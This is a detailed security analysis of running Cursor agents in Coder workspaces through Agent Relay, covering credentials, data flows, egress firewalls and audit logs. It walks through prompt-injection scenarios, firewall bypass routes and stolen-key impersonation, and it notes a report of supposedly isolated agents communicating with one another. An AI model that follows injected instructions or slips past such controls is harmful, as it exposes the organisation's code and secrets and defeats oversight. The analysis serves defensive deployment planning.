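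Cursor's pools can create this problem because Cursor lists user number 0 as the owner of any pool worker that logs in with a service account's key. Cursor knows who started the agent, but the customer's controller has to use that information when it creates the machine.

Coder's evidence that companies struggle with this comes from a free online self-assessment, which compares engineering leaders' answers with Coder's own model of how companies adopt AI. Coder (2026) invited leaders to take it in January, and 100 organizations completed it over several weeks, according to Coder's *What 100 Engineering Teams Revealed About AI Maturity* (2026). In Coder's launch post, Shelnutt cited the assessment's finding that only 31% of them governed AI across the whole organization. Shelnutt wrote that the others usually fall short because nobody can trace an agent's actions to a person.

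These respondents chose to take a vendor's test and rated themselves. Leaders who already run agents and worry about controlling them were probably more likely to take part, so the percentages may not apply to companies in general. Shelnutt's explanation is narrower than Coder's April account, which described a gap in infrastructure, governance and measurement.

Coder's example of the unnamed financial institution is weaker evidence, because Coder doesn't explain which part of the audits became faster or how many audits it counted. Still, linking activity to named users could plausibly save auditors a lot of searching.

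### Matching a request to a Coder user

Agent Relay looks for a member of the pool's Coder organization whose email address matches the one Cursor reports for the request. Coder requires an exact match, except for capitalization. If Agent Relay finds a match, it has Coder build the workspace with that member as the owner. The developer who asked for the currency-rounding fix therefore owns the workspace where the agent makes it.

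Shelnutt said this step checks the request against the company's identity provider, the system that manages employees' logins. Coder's documentation mentions only comparing it with the email addresses on Coder accounts. If a developer is a.meyer@bank.example in Cursor and anna.meyer@bank.example in Coder, Agent Relay refuses the request even if the identity provider lists both addresses for the same person. Coder advises administrators to check for such differences before giving developers access.

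Agent Relay also rejects a request that has no email address or whose matching Coder account is suspended or dormant. It claims the request and immediately marks it as failed, so the developer sees the reason in Cursor's chat instead of waiting for a timeout. With Claude Code, the reason appears only in Agent Relay's logs, according to Coder.

Refusing requests with no email address keeps Agent Relay from falling back on a shared account, but it rules out some unattended work. Cursor promotes service accounts as a way to keep automations running when employees leave or change roles. Its *Service Accounts* suggests using one to start an agent when someone creates a ticket in Linear or when the error-monitoring service Sentry detects a fault. Agent Relay would refuse these jobs, because Coder's example of a request with no email address is one started by a service account.

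Cursor also has an Automations feature that starts agents on a schedule or in response to an event. An automation shared with a team runs either as the team's service account or as the member who created it, depending on how the team shares it. Agent Relay should accept one that runs as its creator if Cursor reports the creator's email address. A nightly check for vulnerable packages would then run unattended under that person's name, and it would stop working once the bank suspended their Coder account. A bank that doesn't want this could run unattended agents in a separate pool with a different controller. It can't send them to Cursor's cloud instead if it requires all agents to use self-hosted machines.

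### The service key and the session token

Agent Relay has two credentials of its own. It uses one to log in to Coder. The other is the API key of a Cursor service account, which it uses to read the queue and claim requests. According to Coder, this key never leaves Agent Relay.

The worker receives a more limited credential, a session token that works only for one claim. Agent Relay obtains the token by exchanging the service key when it claims a request. If Cursor cannot issue the token, the claim fails and the request stays in the queue. Coder delivers the token to the workspace as a build secret, a temporary value sent directly to Coder's program there. That program places the token in an environment variable, a named value that other programs on the machine can read.

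The provisioner runs Terraform, which keeps a state file describing what it has built, and that file can contain passwords in readable form. The token doesn't pass through the provisioner, so it doesn't appear in the state file or the build parameters, and nobody can retrieve it through Coder's API.

Coder introduced build secrets for this purpose in version 1.0.0 of its Cursor module. The module still reserves a template parameter named `agent_relay_credential`, which suggests that older versions passed a credential as an ordinary parameter. A bank that took part in early access should check its old Terraform state and replace the service key if it finds a copy there.

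The session token lasts at most seven days, and stops working sooner if the claim ends or an administrator deletes the service key that created it. According to Cursor's description of its standard setup, its ready-made controller instead passes the service key itself to the script that starts each worker. An agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to read the key, so malicious instructions in a file could trick the agent into revealing a credential for the whole team.

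A thief with the service key could read the team's queue, including employee email addresses and repository names. The thief could also claim a waiting request and connect a different machine as its worker. The agent would then send its tool calls to the thief, who could return false results. The key can also start new agents on any repository the bank has authorized in Cursor's GitHub app. If the bank allows agents to run in Cursor's cloud, the thief could use one to read the code. Cursor sets no spending limit on a new service account by default, so the bank might also face a large bill.

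The key can also create one-hour tokens for any active team member. Cursor intends these tokens for workers, but it also accepts them for other operations, such as changing the member's stored secrets. If it accepts them for starting agents too, someone who stole the key could start a session in an employee's name. Agent Relay would then build the workspace for that employee, and the session would be wrongly attributed to them in the bank's records.

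A stolen session token is much less useful to a thief. The thief could pose as the worker for one agent, see that agent's tool calls and return false results, but could not read the queue, start other agents or log in to the Git host. To steal the token, the thief would normally need access to the workspace, and could already read the code there.

If the service key leaks, the bank should delete it rather than suspend the account. Cursor says that deleting a key ends the session tokens created with it, but doesn't say whether suspending the account does too. Deleting the key would interrupt any agents using those tokens. Agent Relay reads its keys only at startup, so the administrator must store the new key and restart Agent Relay before more sessions can begin. A bank that replaces keys regularly should do so outside working hours.

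### Git access

The session token works only with Cursor, so the agent needs other credentials to clone or push code. (Cursor's own access to the repositories is a separate connection.) Coder can provide Git credentials through external authentication, in which each developer links a Git account to Coder. The template must declare which Git provider it uses. When Git needs a password for an HTTPS address, Coder's program in the workspace supplies the token from the workspace owner's linked account.

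Agent Relay builds the workspace for the matched developer, so the agent uses that developer's Git access. The Git host can apply the developer's existing permissions and record pushes under the developer's account. But the agent may receive more access than it needs. For example, fixing the currency-rounding test requires access to one repository, while a senior engineer's token might allow changes to hundreds.

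An administrator can instead put a Git credential in the image the template uses to build workspaces, which gives every session access to it. Suppose a contractor is allowed to open only the mobile app's repository, but the shared credential can also open the payments repository. If the contractor and the payments developers use the same template, the contractor can ask an agent to read the payments code. The Git host would record the shared account rather than the contractor, leaving the bank with the problem Agent Relay is supposed to solve. Coder recommends short-lived credentials with as few permissions as possible, and separate pools for repositories that need different credentials.

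Requiring linked accounts can conflict with using prebuilt workspaces. If a template requires a linked account, Coder won't build a workspace for a developer who hasn't linked one. The placeholder user who first owns a prebuilt workspace cannot link an account, so the administrator has to make the link optional. A developer who forgot to link an account may then receive a workspace and find out only when the agent fails to download private code.

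Coder's promise about commits depends on how administrators configure Git. Shelnutt wrote that an agent's commits, which are saved changes in Git, carry the same attribution as a human developer's, but Git takes the author's name and email address from its settings, regardless of which account later pushes the commit. Coder tells administrators to set this identity in the image, because commits fail without one. If the image contains a single generic identity, every agent's commits will list the same author, even though the pushes use different developers' accounts.

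A startup script could fill in the workspace owner's name and address instead. But an agent that can run Git commands can still change them, so an investigator should rely on the Git host's record of who pushed the code.

Agents may also need passwords for package registries or databases. Cursor can store secrets for cloud agents, but it sends them to pool workers only if an administrator has enabled syncing and the worker starts with the corresponding option. Otherwise the bank has to supply them itself, and any password it puts in the image is available to every session, like a shared Git credential.

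### Who started a session and who gave the instructions

An email match identifies the Cursor account that started a session, so it is only as reliable as the login to that account. Someone who took over a developer's Cursor account could start an agent and get a workspace with the developer's Git access without logging in to Coder. The bank therefore needs to protect Cursor logins as carefully as Coder logins.

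Cursor can also give a controller a signed token that names the agent's owner and expires after five minutes. Another system, such as a password store, could check the signature before releasing a secret, instead of trusting the name the controller supplied. This check would not detect a stolen account, however, because Cursor would still sign the account owner's name.

Even when the right person starts the session, the agent may follow instructions that someone else wrote. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to copy test data into another repository. A support employee pastes the message into a ticket, and a developer asks an agent to fix the reported fault. The agent may then follow the hidden instruction, which is known as prompt injection. It would do so in the developer's workspace with the developer's Git access, so the records would name the developer, who may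 never have seen the hidden text. To find the cause, an investigator would also need the conversation and the ticket.

At launch, Coder said the environment would block a prompt injection that pushed an agent toward unauthorized resources. Matching the agent's access to a developer's helps only if the developer can't access the resource either. If the developer has write access to another repository, the Git host will accept the agent's change to it.

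Teammates with access to the repository can view a colleague's agent but can't send it messages, according to a reply in the Cursor support forum thread *Team-level cloud agents?*. However, if an administrator allows sharing of the optional live workspace, teammates can type commands in its terminal, and those commands run in a workspace that belongs to the agent's owner. A bank that relies on workspace ownership to identify people should leave sharing off.

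Suspending a developer's Coder account doesn't stop an agent that is already running, because Agent Relay checks the account only when a session starts. If the bank dismisses a developer at two o'clock but leaves the Cursor account active, the developer can keep messaging the agent. Each completed turn restarts the one-hour wait, so the workspace could remain available well into the evening. Agent Relay should refuse the developer once a follow-up requires a new workspace. To cut off access immediately, the bank has to suspend the Coder account, remove the developer from Cursor, delete any running workspaces and revoke the linked Git token.

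## What still leaves the customer's network

Coder promised in the launch announcement that with Agent Relay, "Code does not leave". The same day, Pertschuk acknowledged that tool results may contain code and wrote that Cursor may process and store transcripts, the records of an agent's conversations and actions. In that week's guide to pools, Cursor listed two things that leave the customer's network: the pieces of files that the model reads, and artifacts, which are the screenshots, videos and log references that an agent produces to show its work.

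By November, Cursor had published a longer list that also included terminal output, diffs (line-by-line records of a change) and results from tools on the customer's machine. Cursor says the full working copy of the code, the build cache and the credentials stored on the machine stay there.

Cursor's account fits the design better than Coder's promise does, because the model can find faults only in code that the worker has sent it. The full working copy stays inside the customer's network, but the worker sends out the parts that the model reads.

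Whether a bank can accept this depends on the wording of its policy. Cursor's *Choose where Cloud Agents run* recommends self-hosted machines to firms whose written policies require the working copy and the tool calls to stay inside their perimeter. Agent Relay meets that requirement, but not a policy that forbids sending any source code to an outside supplier. Toni Adams, a partnerships director at SpaceXAI, said in Coder's announcement that security policies require sensitive information to stay on a company's own infrastructure. If a bank's policy says that and counts source code as sensitive, using Agent Relay violates it, because source code leaves the bank's infrastructure when an agent opens a file.

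### One test fix, step by step

Suppose the failing currency-rounding test is in a repository of 20,000 files. The developer's request reaches Cursor before Coder has built a workspace. If the developer pastes in an error report with a customer's name in it, Cursor receives the name, and no firewall rule on the workspace can prevent that. The agent then works through these steps:

| Step | What Cursor receives | What stays behind |
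|---|---|---|
| Search for the rounding function | File names and matching lines | The rest of those files and all files without a match |
| Read a file | The file's contents, or the part the agent requested | The other files |
| Run the test | Terminal output, including the error and any values the test prints | The test database and the build cache |
| Edit the file | The diff; the model wrote the new code, so Cursor already has it | The rest of the working copy |
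| Take a screenshot | The image, plus an uploaded copy if the agent saves it as an artifact | Application data that isn't on the screen |
| Push the change | The command's output, such as the branch name | The Git credential; the commit goes directly from the workspace to the Git host |

A security team could easily overlook data in test output. A failing test often prints the expected and actual values. If the bank tests with copies of real payments, those values may include account numbers, which then go to Cursor with the error message. Using invented test data avoids this.

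An agent would normally need only a few files for a fix like this, and agents rarely need a whole repository, so the full working copy usually stays on the customer's network. But Cursor documents no limit on how much of the repository an agent may read or send. A command that printed every file in a folder would send all their contents to Cursor.

### When a command prints a password

Suppose the test fails because it can't log in to its database, and the agent looks for the cause by listing the machine's environment variables, one of which contains the database password. The command runs inside the bank, but its output goes to Cursor, which passes it to the model and can keep it in the transcript. According to Cursor, team administrators can retrieve transcripts for any repository they have access to. The bank should treat the password as exposed and change it.

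Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes a type of secret called a Runtime Secret, which programs can use normally but whose value Cursor replaces with a placeholder in tool results, transcripts and commits. Cursor describes this for agents on its own machines and doesn't say whether it also works on a customer's workers. Cursor would presumably have to know a password to recognize it, so the feature wouldn't protect one that the bank keeps only in its own password store unless the bank first gave it to Cursor.

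Cursor's *Security overview* also suggests listing sensitive files in an ignore file, which keeps them out of the agent's context. That should help when the agent opens files in the usual way, but Cursor doesn't say whether the ignore file also stops a terminal command from printing them. A safer approach is to give workspaces only short-lived credentials for test systems, so a leaked credential is of little use.

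### Artifacts

By default, the worker uploads artifacts to storage that Cursor manages, so they can appear in pull requests and on Cursor's dashboard. A bank can stop this by blocking the storage addresses. The agent keeps working, but reviewers no longer see its screenshots and videos and may have to run the program themselves to check a change. They may not realize anything is missing. A reply in the Cursor support forum thread *V1 artifacts not listed for finished runs (self-hosted workers)* explains that when an upload is blocked, the run ends normally with no error and an empty list of artifacts.

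Cursor has changed its instructions for blocking uploads since the launch. In September, it told customers to block one storage host, `cloud-agent-artifacts`. By November, workers were uploading to `agent-stores` and using the old host only as a backup, so Cursor now tells customers to block both. If a bank had blocked only the first host and left other addresses open, its workers could have resumed uploading screenshots without anyone at the bank changing a setting.

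A bank that allows only approved addresses would have avoided that problem, but it could end up blocking the new host. Coder's instructions for Agent Relay include the older host in the list of addresses to allow, but not the new one. If a bank follows that list, its workers will probably upload through the backup. Coder does tell customers to check Cursor's own list before they finalize their firewall rules.

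Screenshots can still leave the network when the bank blocks both hosts. When an agent controls a desktop, the model needs screenshots, which go to Cursor with the other tool results. The bank can prevent this only by leaving desktop control off, but then the agent can't click through an application to test it.

Two optional features send still more. Desktop sharing streams the agent's screen through Cursor, and the live workspace relays its files and terminal. A third option posts artifacts such as screenshots in GitHub pull requests. GitHub can display the images only if they have public addresses, so anyone who has the hard-to-guess link can open them without logging in. A bank whose screenshots might show customer data should leave this option off.

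### Connections that bypass the workspace

Agents can also get data from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that connect them to outside tools such as ticket systems and databases. A command-type MCP server runs on the worker, but Cursor's backend connects to HTTP MCP servers, which have a web address. If an agent looks up a ticket in an online ticket system through an HTTP server, the ticket goes directly from that system to Cursor, so a firewall around the workspace can't block or record the transfer.

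The bank can close this route by allowing only command-type servers, but an agent can read those servers' configuration and credentials. Cursor recommends HTTP servers because their login details never reach the agent's machine. Allowing only command-type servers also keeps little data inside the bank's network, because the results still go to Cursor with the agent's other tool results. Command-type servers are most useful for internal services that Cursor's backend can't reach.

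Cursor's access to the repositories is a larger exception to Coder's promise. Coder tells customers to connect Cursor's source-control integration to every repository that developers will select. On GitHub, Cursor asks for permission to read and write the repositories that agents will edit. With Agent Relay, the workspace can clone the code with its own credentials, but Cursor could still use its permission to read the whole repository from the Git host.

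Nothing in Cursor's documentation suggests that Cursor makes its own copy of the code when an agent runs on a customer's machine. But the bank has to trust Cursor not to, and to protect its access to the code from attackers, because the location of the workspace doesn't affect either risk. This matters most to a bank that runs its own Git server, since code kept on GitHub's public service is already with an outside supplier.

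An administrator can limit Cursor's access to selected repositories. A bank may also be able to avoid the connection entirely if it uses an any-repository pool and its developers start agents without selecting a repository. Cursor describes this arrangement for private GitLab servers, where the worker uses a Git credential from the customer's machine and doesn't need Cursor's own GitLab login. The developer then has to tell the agent which repository to clone, and Cursor can't check the developer's access before the session starts. The agent would probably have to open pull requests with the bank's own tools.

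### Which addresses the bank can block

Each worker needs to reach several addresses, and the effect of blocking one varies greatly by address. The table lists the host names from Cursor's firewall instructions, without their domains.

| Host | Purpose | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| `api2` or `api2direct` | Carries the agent session | The agent can't start or continue |
| `api3` | Receives worker metrics | Not documented |
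| `downloads` | Supplies the worker software and updates | An installed worker keeps running but can't update |
| `agent-stores` and `cloud-agent-artifacts` | Receive artifacts | With both blocked, uploads fail but the session continues |
| Microsoft storage host | Supplies software for the live workspace | The live workspace can't start; the agent continues |
| The bank's Git host | Supplies and receives code | The agent can't clone or push |

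The workspace also has to reach the bank's Coder server, and Agent Relay has to reach a separate Cursor address to read the queue. Cursor rejects outdated versions of the worker software, so a bank that blocks `downloads` has to add new versions to the workspace image.

The artifact hosts are on Amazon's storage service, and some firewalls can allow them only with a wildcard rule that covers every storage account in the same Amazon region. Cursor warns against such a rule because an attacker could open an account in that region and trick an agent into uploading code to it. A bank with such a firewall would be safer without artifacts.

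A bank can therefore block uploads and optional features at the firewall, but it can't keep the code that the model reads from leaving its network, because that code travels through the session hosts along with the tool calls.

### What Privacy Mode covers

Cursor's Privacy Mode setting mainly concerns training. When it is on, neither Cursor nor the model companies may train on the customer's code, including code that a self-hosted worker sends. According to Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*, it is on by default for Enterprise teams, and an administrator can prevent members from turning it off. If an agent starts with Privacy Mode off, turning it on does not affect that agent until it finishes.

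Code still reaches the model companies when Privacy Mode is on. Most models run under zero-data-retention agreements, in which the company promises not to store requests or responses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are exceptions because Anthropic stores their inputs and outputs for automated and human reviews meant to prevent harm, though it doesn't train on them. An administrator has to approve this storage before anyone on the team can use these models. The approval applies to the whole team, but an Enterprise administrator can still limit which groups may select the models.

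Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* refers to zero-retention agreements with "all providers", but it also lets model companies check requests for misuse and store the ones they flag for investigation. ConductAtlas' *Cursor data use privacy overview*, which tracks changes to the document, shows both statements still in the version dated 3 September. A bank whose security team asks agents to analyze malicious code might trigger such a check.

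The developer's choice of model determines which company receives the code. Slack's *Data retention policy*, which covers Cursor's Slack app, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Cursor itself. Code sent to Cursor's own models may also pass through outside firms that run them. If the bank uses its own account with a model company, the code still goes through Cursor, which assembles the final prompt on its servers. The bank has to restrict the available models in Cursor, because Coder can't detect which model an Agent Relay session uses.

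### How long Cursor keeps transcripts, and where

Cursor keeps transcripts indefinitely by default. They contain prompts, the model's responses and tool calls, and can include code, tool output and secrets. Cursor describes this rule for agents on its own machines, but it also stores conversations from Agent Relay sessions. Deleting the workspace therefore doesn't delete any code in the transcript.

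Over time, the stored excerpts could cover much of a repository. If a bank runs 500 sessions a week and each one reads eight files, its agents send Cursor up to 4,000 files a week, or a fifth of the 20,000-file repository if every file is different. Many sessions would read the same files, though, so the transcripts would mostly cover the code that developers are changing.

In its help article, Cursor says it doesn't store customers' "raw code and secrets". This is hard to reconcile with Pertschuk's statement about transcripts, unless "raw code" means the full working copy. In the support forum thread *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, someone replying on Cursor's behalf said that Cursor stores session transcripts and that neither Privacy Mode nor zero retention applies to them. A bank should assume that Cursor keeps any code an agent reads until someone deletes the conversation.

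Customers have gained more control over retention since Cursor posted that reply, when it said retention limits were still in development. They can now delete a conversation and its artifacts through Cursor's API, while archiving an agent only hides it from the dashboard. Some Enterprise teams have early access to a setting that deletes conversations after 90 days. A bank without that setting could write a script to delete each conversation once its workspace is gone, but developers could then no longer resume it. The bank should save a copy first, because investigators may need the conversation to find out why an agent made a change.

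Cursor's Slack listing gives the United States as the storage location. Enterprise customers can pay an extra 10% on model prices to require Cursor to keep inference and data processing there too. The guarantee has exceptions. For example, Cursor can't guarantee which region handles the command when a developer starts an agent from Slack or the web. Cursor is still developing a European option, so a bank that runs its workspaces in Frankfurt could have its transcripts stored in the United States.

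Cursor encrypts stored transcripts, and Enterprise customers can have it use a key they control. This gives them more control over stored data, but the model still has to receive the code in readable form during a session.

### The air-gapped option

Coder states in its documentation that Agent Relay does not make agent sessions air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks), because workspaces must reach the provider's API. In the launch announcement, however, Coder listed air-gapped deployment "where no external access is acceptable" among the things Agent Relay delivers.

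The documentation is right about the product, because blocking Cursor's session hosts stops the agent. The agent therefore could not run in an air-gapped workspace. Coder's own companion post from launch day also described a connection between the workspace and the agent provider's external service (Coder, 2026).

Coder may have meant its platform in general, where human developers can use workspaces without internet access. Coder's *Air-gapped Deployments* explains how to set this up, for instance by supplying a copy of Terraform instead of having Coder download it. If Coder meant the platform, the offer was accurate for its main product but misleading in a list of Agent Relay's features.

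The term can also confuse readers of Cursor's help article, where Cursor recommends any-repository pools for "air-gapped" GitLab servers. The Git server may be unreachable from the internet, but the worker that reads its code is connected to Cursor. A bank that relied on the label could open a route out of a network it meant to isolate. An organization that forbids outside connections would need Coder Agents instead, with a model on its own network.

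## What the workspace can block and record

In the launch announcement, Coder described Agent Relay as part of an "AI Operating Layer", its term for the infrastructure that runs a company's AI tools. Coder said this layer should keep data inside the company, limit each task to the permissions the company has granted it, allow only approved models, record every action and cap spending before it builds up.

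The promise about data fails in a Cursor session because the worker sends Cursor the code that the model reads. The limits on access and the record of actions depend largely on how the bank sets up its workspaces. Coder can't enforce the other two promises, on models and spending, because it has no access to a session's choice of model or its token usage (tokens are the chunks of text by which model companies measure use). The bank has to control both in Cursor.

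### Approved models and spending limits

Coder's AI Gateway passes requests to AI models and records the prompts, token usage and tool calls, according to Coder's *AI Governance*. But in an Agent Relay session, Cursor's cloud sends the model requests, so they bypass the gateway, as Shelnutt acknowledged in Coder's launch post. A firewall can't restrict which model a developer uses either, because the worker contacts the same Cursor addresses for every model. So Coder's launch promise that a bank could define approved models once and have every workspace inherit them doesn't hold for Cursor's agents.

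Cursor offers its own model controls to Enterprise customers, who have to ask its sales team for access. According to Cursor's *Model and Integration Management*, an administrator sets a baseline for the team and can then allow more models for particular groups. A developer may use a model if the team or any of their groups allows it, so a group setting can't take a model away. To keep one model from the payments developers, the administrator would have to block it for the whole team and then allow it for other groups.

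Cursor doesn't immediately enable new models for all Enterprise teams. Since May, administrators have also been able to block whole providers, or to block new providers and model versions by default, according to Cursor's *Model controls, spend management, and usage analytics*. They should also turn off personal API keys, because a developer could otherwise use a private account to send the bank's code to a model company on terms the bank never negotiated.

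Cursor's spending limits are looser than Coder promises. According to Cursor's *Spend limits*, Enterprise customers can set limits for the team, for groups and for individual members, and Cursor applies the highest one that covers a developer. Someone in a group with a $500 limit can spend $500 even if the team's general limit is $200. Spending can also briefly exceed a limit because Cursor takes a little time to enforce it. Administrators can choose "soft" limits, which are meant to avoid interrupting work, but a bank that wants to cap spending needs hard limits.

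Any team member can change the team-wide limit unless an administrator has restricted this permission, one a bank could easily miss. None of these limits covers the bank's own computing bill, which keeps growing while workspaces wait for follow-up messages.

### A separate workspace for each session

Agent Relay comes closest to what Coder promises when it limits what a task can reach. Each session has its own workspace, so an agent that deletes the wrong files or installs a harmful program should damage only a machine that Agent Relay will soon delete.

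The strength of that separation depends on the template. Virtual machines each run their own operating system, while containers on one host share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel flaw could let a program escape its container and reach other sessions. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another, so a bank should test its isolation before relying on it.

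Deleting the workspace doesn't undo anything the agent did elsewhere, such as pushing a harmful change to the Git host or altering a shared test database. The bank therefore also has to limit which systems the workspace can contact and what its credentials allow there.

### How Agent Firewall enforces its rules

Agent Firewall, formerly called Agent Boundaries, is Coder's tool for limiting contact with other systems. It comes with the Premium license that Agent Relay already requires. Coder's *Agent Firewall* calls it a process-level firewall, meaning it restricts particular programs rather than the whole machine. When someone starts a program through Agent Firewall, it puts the program in an isolated network environment and passes its web requests through a proxy, an intermediary on the same machine. The proxy blocks any request to an address that isn't on a list of allowed addresses.

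A rule can specify a domain, a path on that domain and a type of request, such as reading or sending data. Older firewalls often filter by IP address, the number that identifies a server, so they can't distinguish a company's private repository from a public one on the same host where strangers can post (Coder, 2025). With Agent Firewall, the bank could allow the path of the repository containing the currency-rounding test and block the rest of the Git host.

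That works well for a pool that serves a single repository. A general pool uses the same template for every session, so its list must include every repository the developers might need. An administrator may be able to generate a narrower list for each session, because Agent Relay has a template parameter for a repository address. But Coder doesn't document this use, and the agent might be working on several repositories.

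Agent Firewall has two ways of isolating a program:

| | nsjail (the default) | landjail |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A separate network environment, with web traffic redirected to the proxy | A Linux security feature that restricts the program's connections |
| Requirements | Permission to administer the network; Docker containers may need looser security settings | Linux 6.7 or later, but no special permissions |
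| Getting around the proxy | Hard, according to Coder | Possible, by contacting an outside server on the proxy's port number |
| UDP, a type of traffic that web requests mostly don't use | Can control it, but Coder is still building this | No control, so data can leak |
| Other programs in the workspace | Can hide them from the agent, but Coder is still building this | The agent can stop them |

The default provides better network security than landjail, but it requires the bank to give the workspace more power over its host's networking. If the bank's security team forbids those permissions, the bank would have to use landjail and add another firewall outside the workspace, because an attacker could get around landjail by running a server on port 8080, the proxy's usual port.

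Agent Firewall also returns dummy answers when a program looks up a website's address. Otherwise, a program could send stolen data out of the network by hiding it in the names it looks up. Administrators can turn on real lookups for software that needs them, but Coder warns in its command reference that this makes such leaks possible again.

### Whether Agent Firewall is on

According to Coder's documentation, an administrator has to add a module to the template, write the list of allowed addresses and start the agent through Agent Firewall. This differs from Shelnutt's statement at launch that the firewall would "apply automatically" to work inside a Coder workspace. Unlike Coder, GitHub limits its Copilot agent's internet access with a firewall by default.

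Coder's guide to Agent Relay for Cursor doesn't mention Agent Firewall, and its sample template adds only the module that starts the Cursor worker. A bank could therefore add Agent Firewall to its template and still start the worker outside it. An administrator can check by having an agent request a harmless page that isn't on the firewall's allowlist. The request should fail, and Coder's server should log the refusal.

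Shelnutt's example of a bank is also confusing, because Agent Firewall allows connections only to the bank's Git host and its store of software packages. A worker restricted to those two addresses couldn't contact Cursor, so the session would never start. Either Shelnutt left Cursor's addresses out of the example, or the firewall in it covers only some of the programs in the workspace.

Coder also promised to enforce a single egress policy (the rules on which outside addresses a machine may contact) for both developers and agents in every workspace. A process-level firewall can't enforce that policy alone, because it doesn't restrict programs that start outside it. The bank should also put a network firewall around the workspaces to cover every program and every type of traffic, including database connections. Agent Firewall adds finer rules about paths and request types.

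### What a misled agent can still do

These limits matter most in a prompt injection, when an agent follows an attacker's instructions.

In *"Your AI, My Shell"*, Liu, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They planted malicious instructions in the kind of outside material that developers bring into their projects, then tested whether Cursor and GitHub Copilot would carry them out. The 314 instructions covered 70 techniques from a public catalog of attackers' methods. In the most vulnerable set-up, 84% of the attacks got the agent to run a malicious command.

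That is the highest rate in the study, and it applies to coding editors with 2025 models, so it doesn't predict how often an attack would succeed against a Cursor cloud agent now. But much lower rates would still be a problem. If a model followed only 1% of such instructions and each attempt were independent, an attacker who planted 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A bank designing its workspaces should assume that some attack will get past the model.

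Suppose an agent reads a ticket with hidden text in a workspace that may contact only Cursor, the bank's Coder server, its Git host and its package store. Whether the attack works then depends on what the hidden text asks for:

| Attempt | Does the egress policy stop it? |
|---|---|
| Send source code to the attacker's website | Yes |
| Download a program from an unknown site | Yes, but the package store may offer a malicious package |
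| Copy code to another repository on the Git host | Only if a rule blocks that repository's path |
| Hide a security flaw in the fix and open a pull request | No |
| Print a password that the workspace can read | No; the output goes to Cursor |
| Put code in an online ticket through an HTTP MCP server | No; Cursor's backend makes the connection |

Coder's claim that the environment blocks a prompt injection is accurate for the website and the unknown download. These cases matter because the simplest way for attackers to collect data is to have it sent to their own server. The policy also doesn't rely on the model noticing the injection.

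The Git host is harder to block because the agent needs it to do its job. If the bank runs its own host, an attacker outside the bank usually can't read repositories there, so copied code may stay out of reach. If the bank uses GitHub's public service and allows the whole domain, the attacker can create a repository there and put its password in the hidden text. The agent could then push the bank's code to that repository without contacting a forbidden address. A rule for the right path or a network that allows only the bank's own repositories would block this.

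Allowing Cursor's addresses may create a similar problem. A firewall that allows a service generally allows it for every account, so an attacker with a Cursor account might find a way to send data to that account. Cursor doesn't describe a protection against this for self-hosted workers. Starting the worker outside Agent Firewall and running its commands inside would help, because the commands wouldn't need Cursor's addresses, but Coder doesn't document this setup.

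Egress policies can't separate harmful code changes from good ones. An agent that quietly weakens a check on payments sends the same kinds of requests to the Git host as one that repairs it. The bank has to catch the harmful change in review, ideally with a Git host rule that requires another person's approval before anyone can merge an agent's pull request.

The bank needs Cursor's own settings to control connections that Cursor's backend makes. Enterprise administrators can list the MCP servers that developers may use and restrict each server to particular tools, for example to let agents read tickets but not write them. If an administrator approves a server but leaves its tool list empty, Cursor allows all of that server's tools.

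### Which records exist after a session

At launch, Coder promised a log of everything each agent "accessed, executed, changed, and was blocked from doing". Coder's documentation doesn't describe any single log that contains all of this. A bank can assemble most of it from several systems, but some of the most useful records aren't collected by default.

| Record | Where the bank finds it | On by default? |
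|---|---|---|
| A workspace's creation, deletion and owner | Coder's audit log | Yes |
| Allowed and blocked web requests | Coder's server logs | No; needs Agent Firewall |
| The worker module's own messages | The workspace, until Agent Relay deletes it | Yes |
| Commands, file edits and their results | Cursor's transcript, or an export to the bank | Transcript yes, export no |
| Changes to Cursor's settings and keys | Cursor's audit log | Yes |

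Suppose the agent working on the currency-rounding test tried to contact an unknown website at 2:05 p.m., and Agent Firewall blocked the request. An investigator could use Coder's audit log to find out whose workspace the agent was using. The firewall's log would add the full web address, the type of request, the time and the decision to block it, but not the contents of the request or the command that sent it. If the firewall had allowed the request, its log wouldn't show whether the website accepted it.

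The investigator has to get the command from Cursor or from a record the bank made itself. The worker module's messages disappear with the workspace unless the bank copies them to central storage first. Coder advertises "full observability" on its joint product page with Cursor, but the items it lists are workspace activity, session and user identity, and workspace creation and deletion, not commands.

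Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring* states that the company's audit log never includes prompts, agents' output or generated code. The log does record other information, such as who turned off the requirement to use self-hosted machines. It also records when a service account's key creates a token for a team member, which could help a bank detect a thief using a stolen key. It doesn't record failed sign-ins.

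### Getting the commands and results from Cursor

The fullest record a bank can receive is an optional feed of usage data. According to Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export*, Cursor can send an Enterprise customer the developers' prompts, the agents' final responses, and the input and result of every finished tool call. The investigator would see the command that tried to contact the website and the file the agent read just before. Cursor produces the feed on its own servers, so an agent that takes over the workspace can't delete entries from it. The feed should also include calls to HTTP MCP servers, which the bank can't record in the workspace.

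An administrator has to turn on three settings to get tool calls in the export: one for the team, one for conversation content and one for tool inputs and results. Cursor doesn't send anything from before the settings were on, so a bank that turns them on only after an incident won't get the tool calls from it. Teams with an older version of Privacy Mode can't use this part of the export.

Cursor also deliberately omits some data from the record. It cuts each tool input or result off at 8 KiB, about 200 lines of code at 40 characters a line. If the agent printed a longer file, the bank would receive only the beginning, in an entry marked as cut. Cursor removes screenshots and tries to remove passwords and email addresses, but warns that it can't recognize every secret. The collected records therefore need the same protection as the source code.

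To receive the feed, the bank has to let Cursor reach its collecting server from the public internet. Agent Relay otherwise avoids inbound connections. The bank can accept traffic only from Cursor's published addresses and put the server outside its main network, but its security team still has to approve the connection.

The feed contains only the model's final response to each message, so its reasoning between actions stays with Cursor. An investigator can establish that the agent read a ticket and then ran a harmful command, but has to infer that the ticket caused it.

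### Recording commands inside the workspace

A bank that doesn't want the inbound connection can use hooks, which are scripts that run when an agent takes certain actions, such as editing a file. Cursor recommends them for logging development activity. Cursor says Enterprise customers can use both hooks from the repository and hooks that an administrator manages centrally on self-hosted workers. The central ones are better for auditing, because an agent can edit files in the repository.

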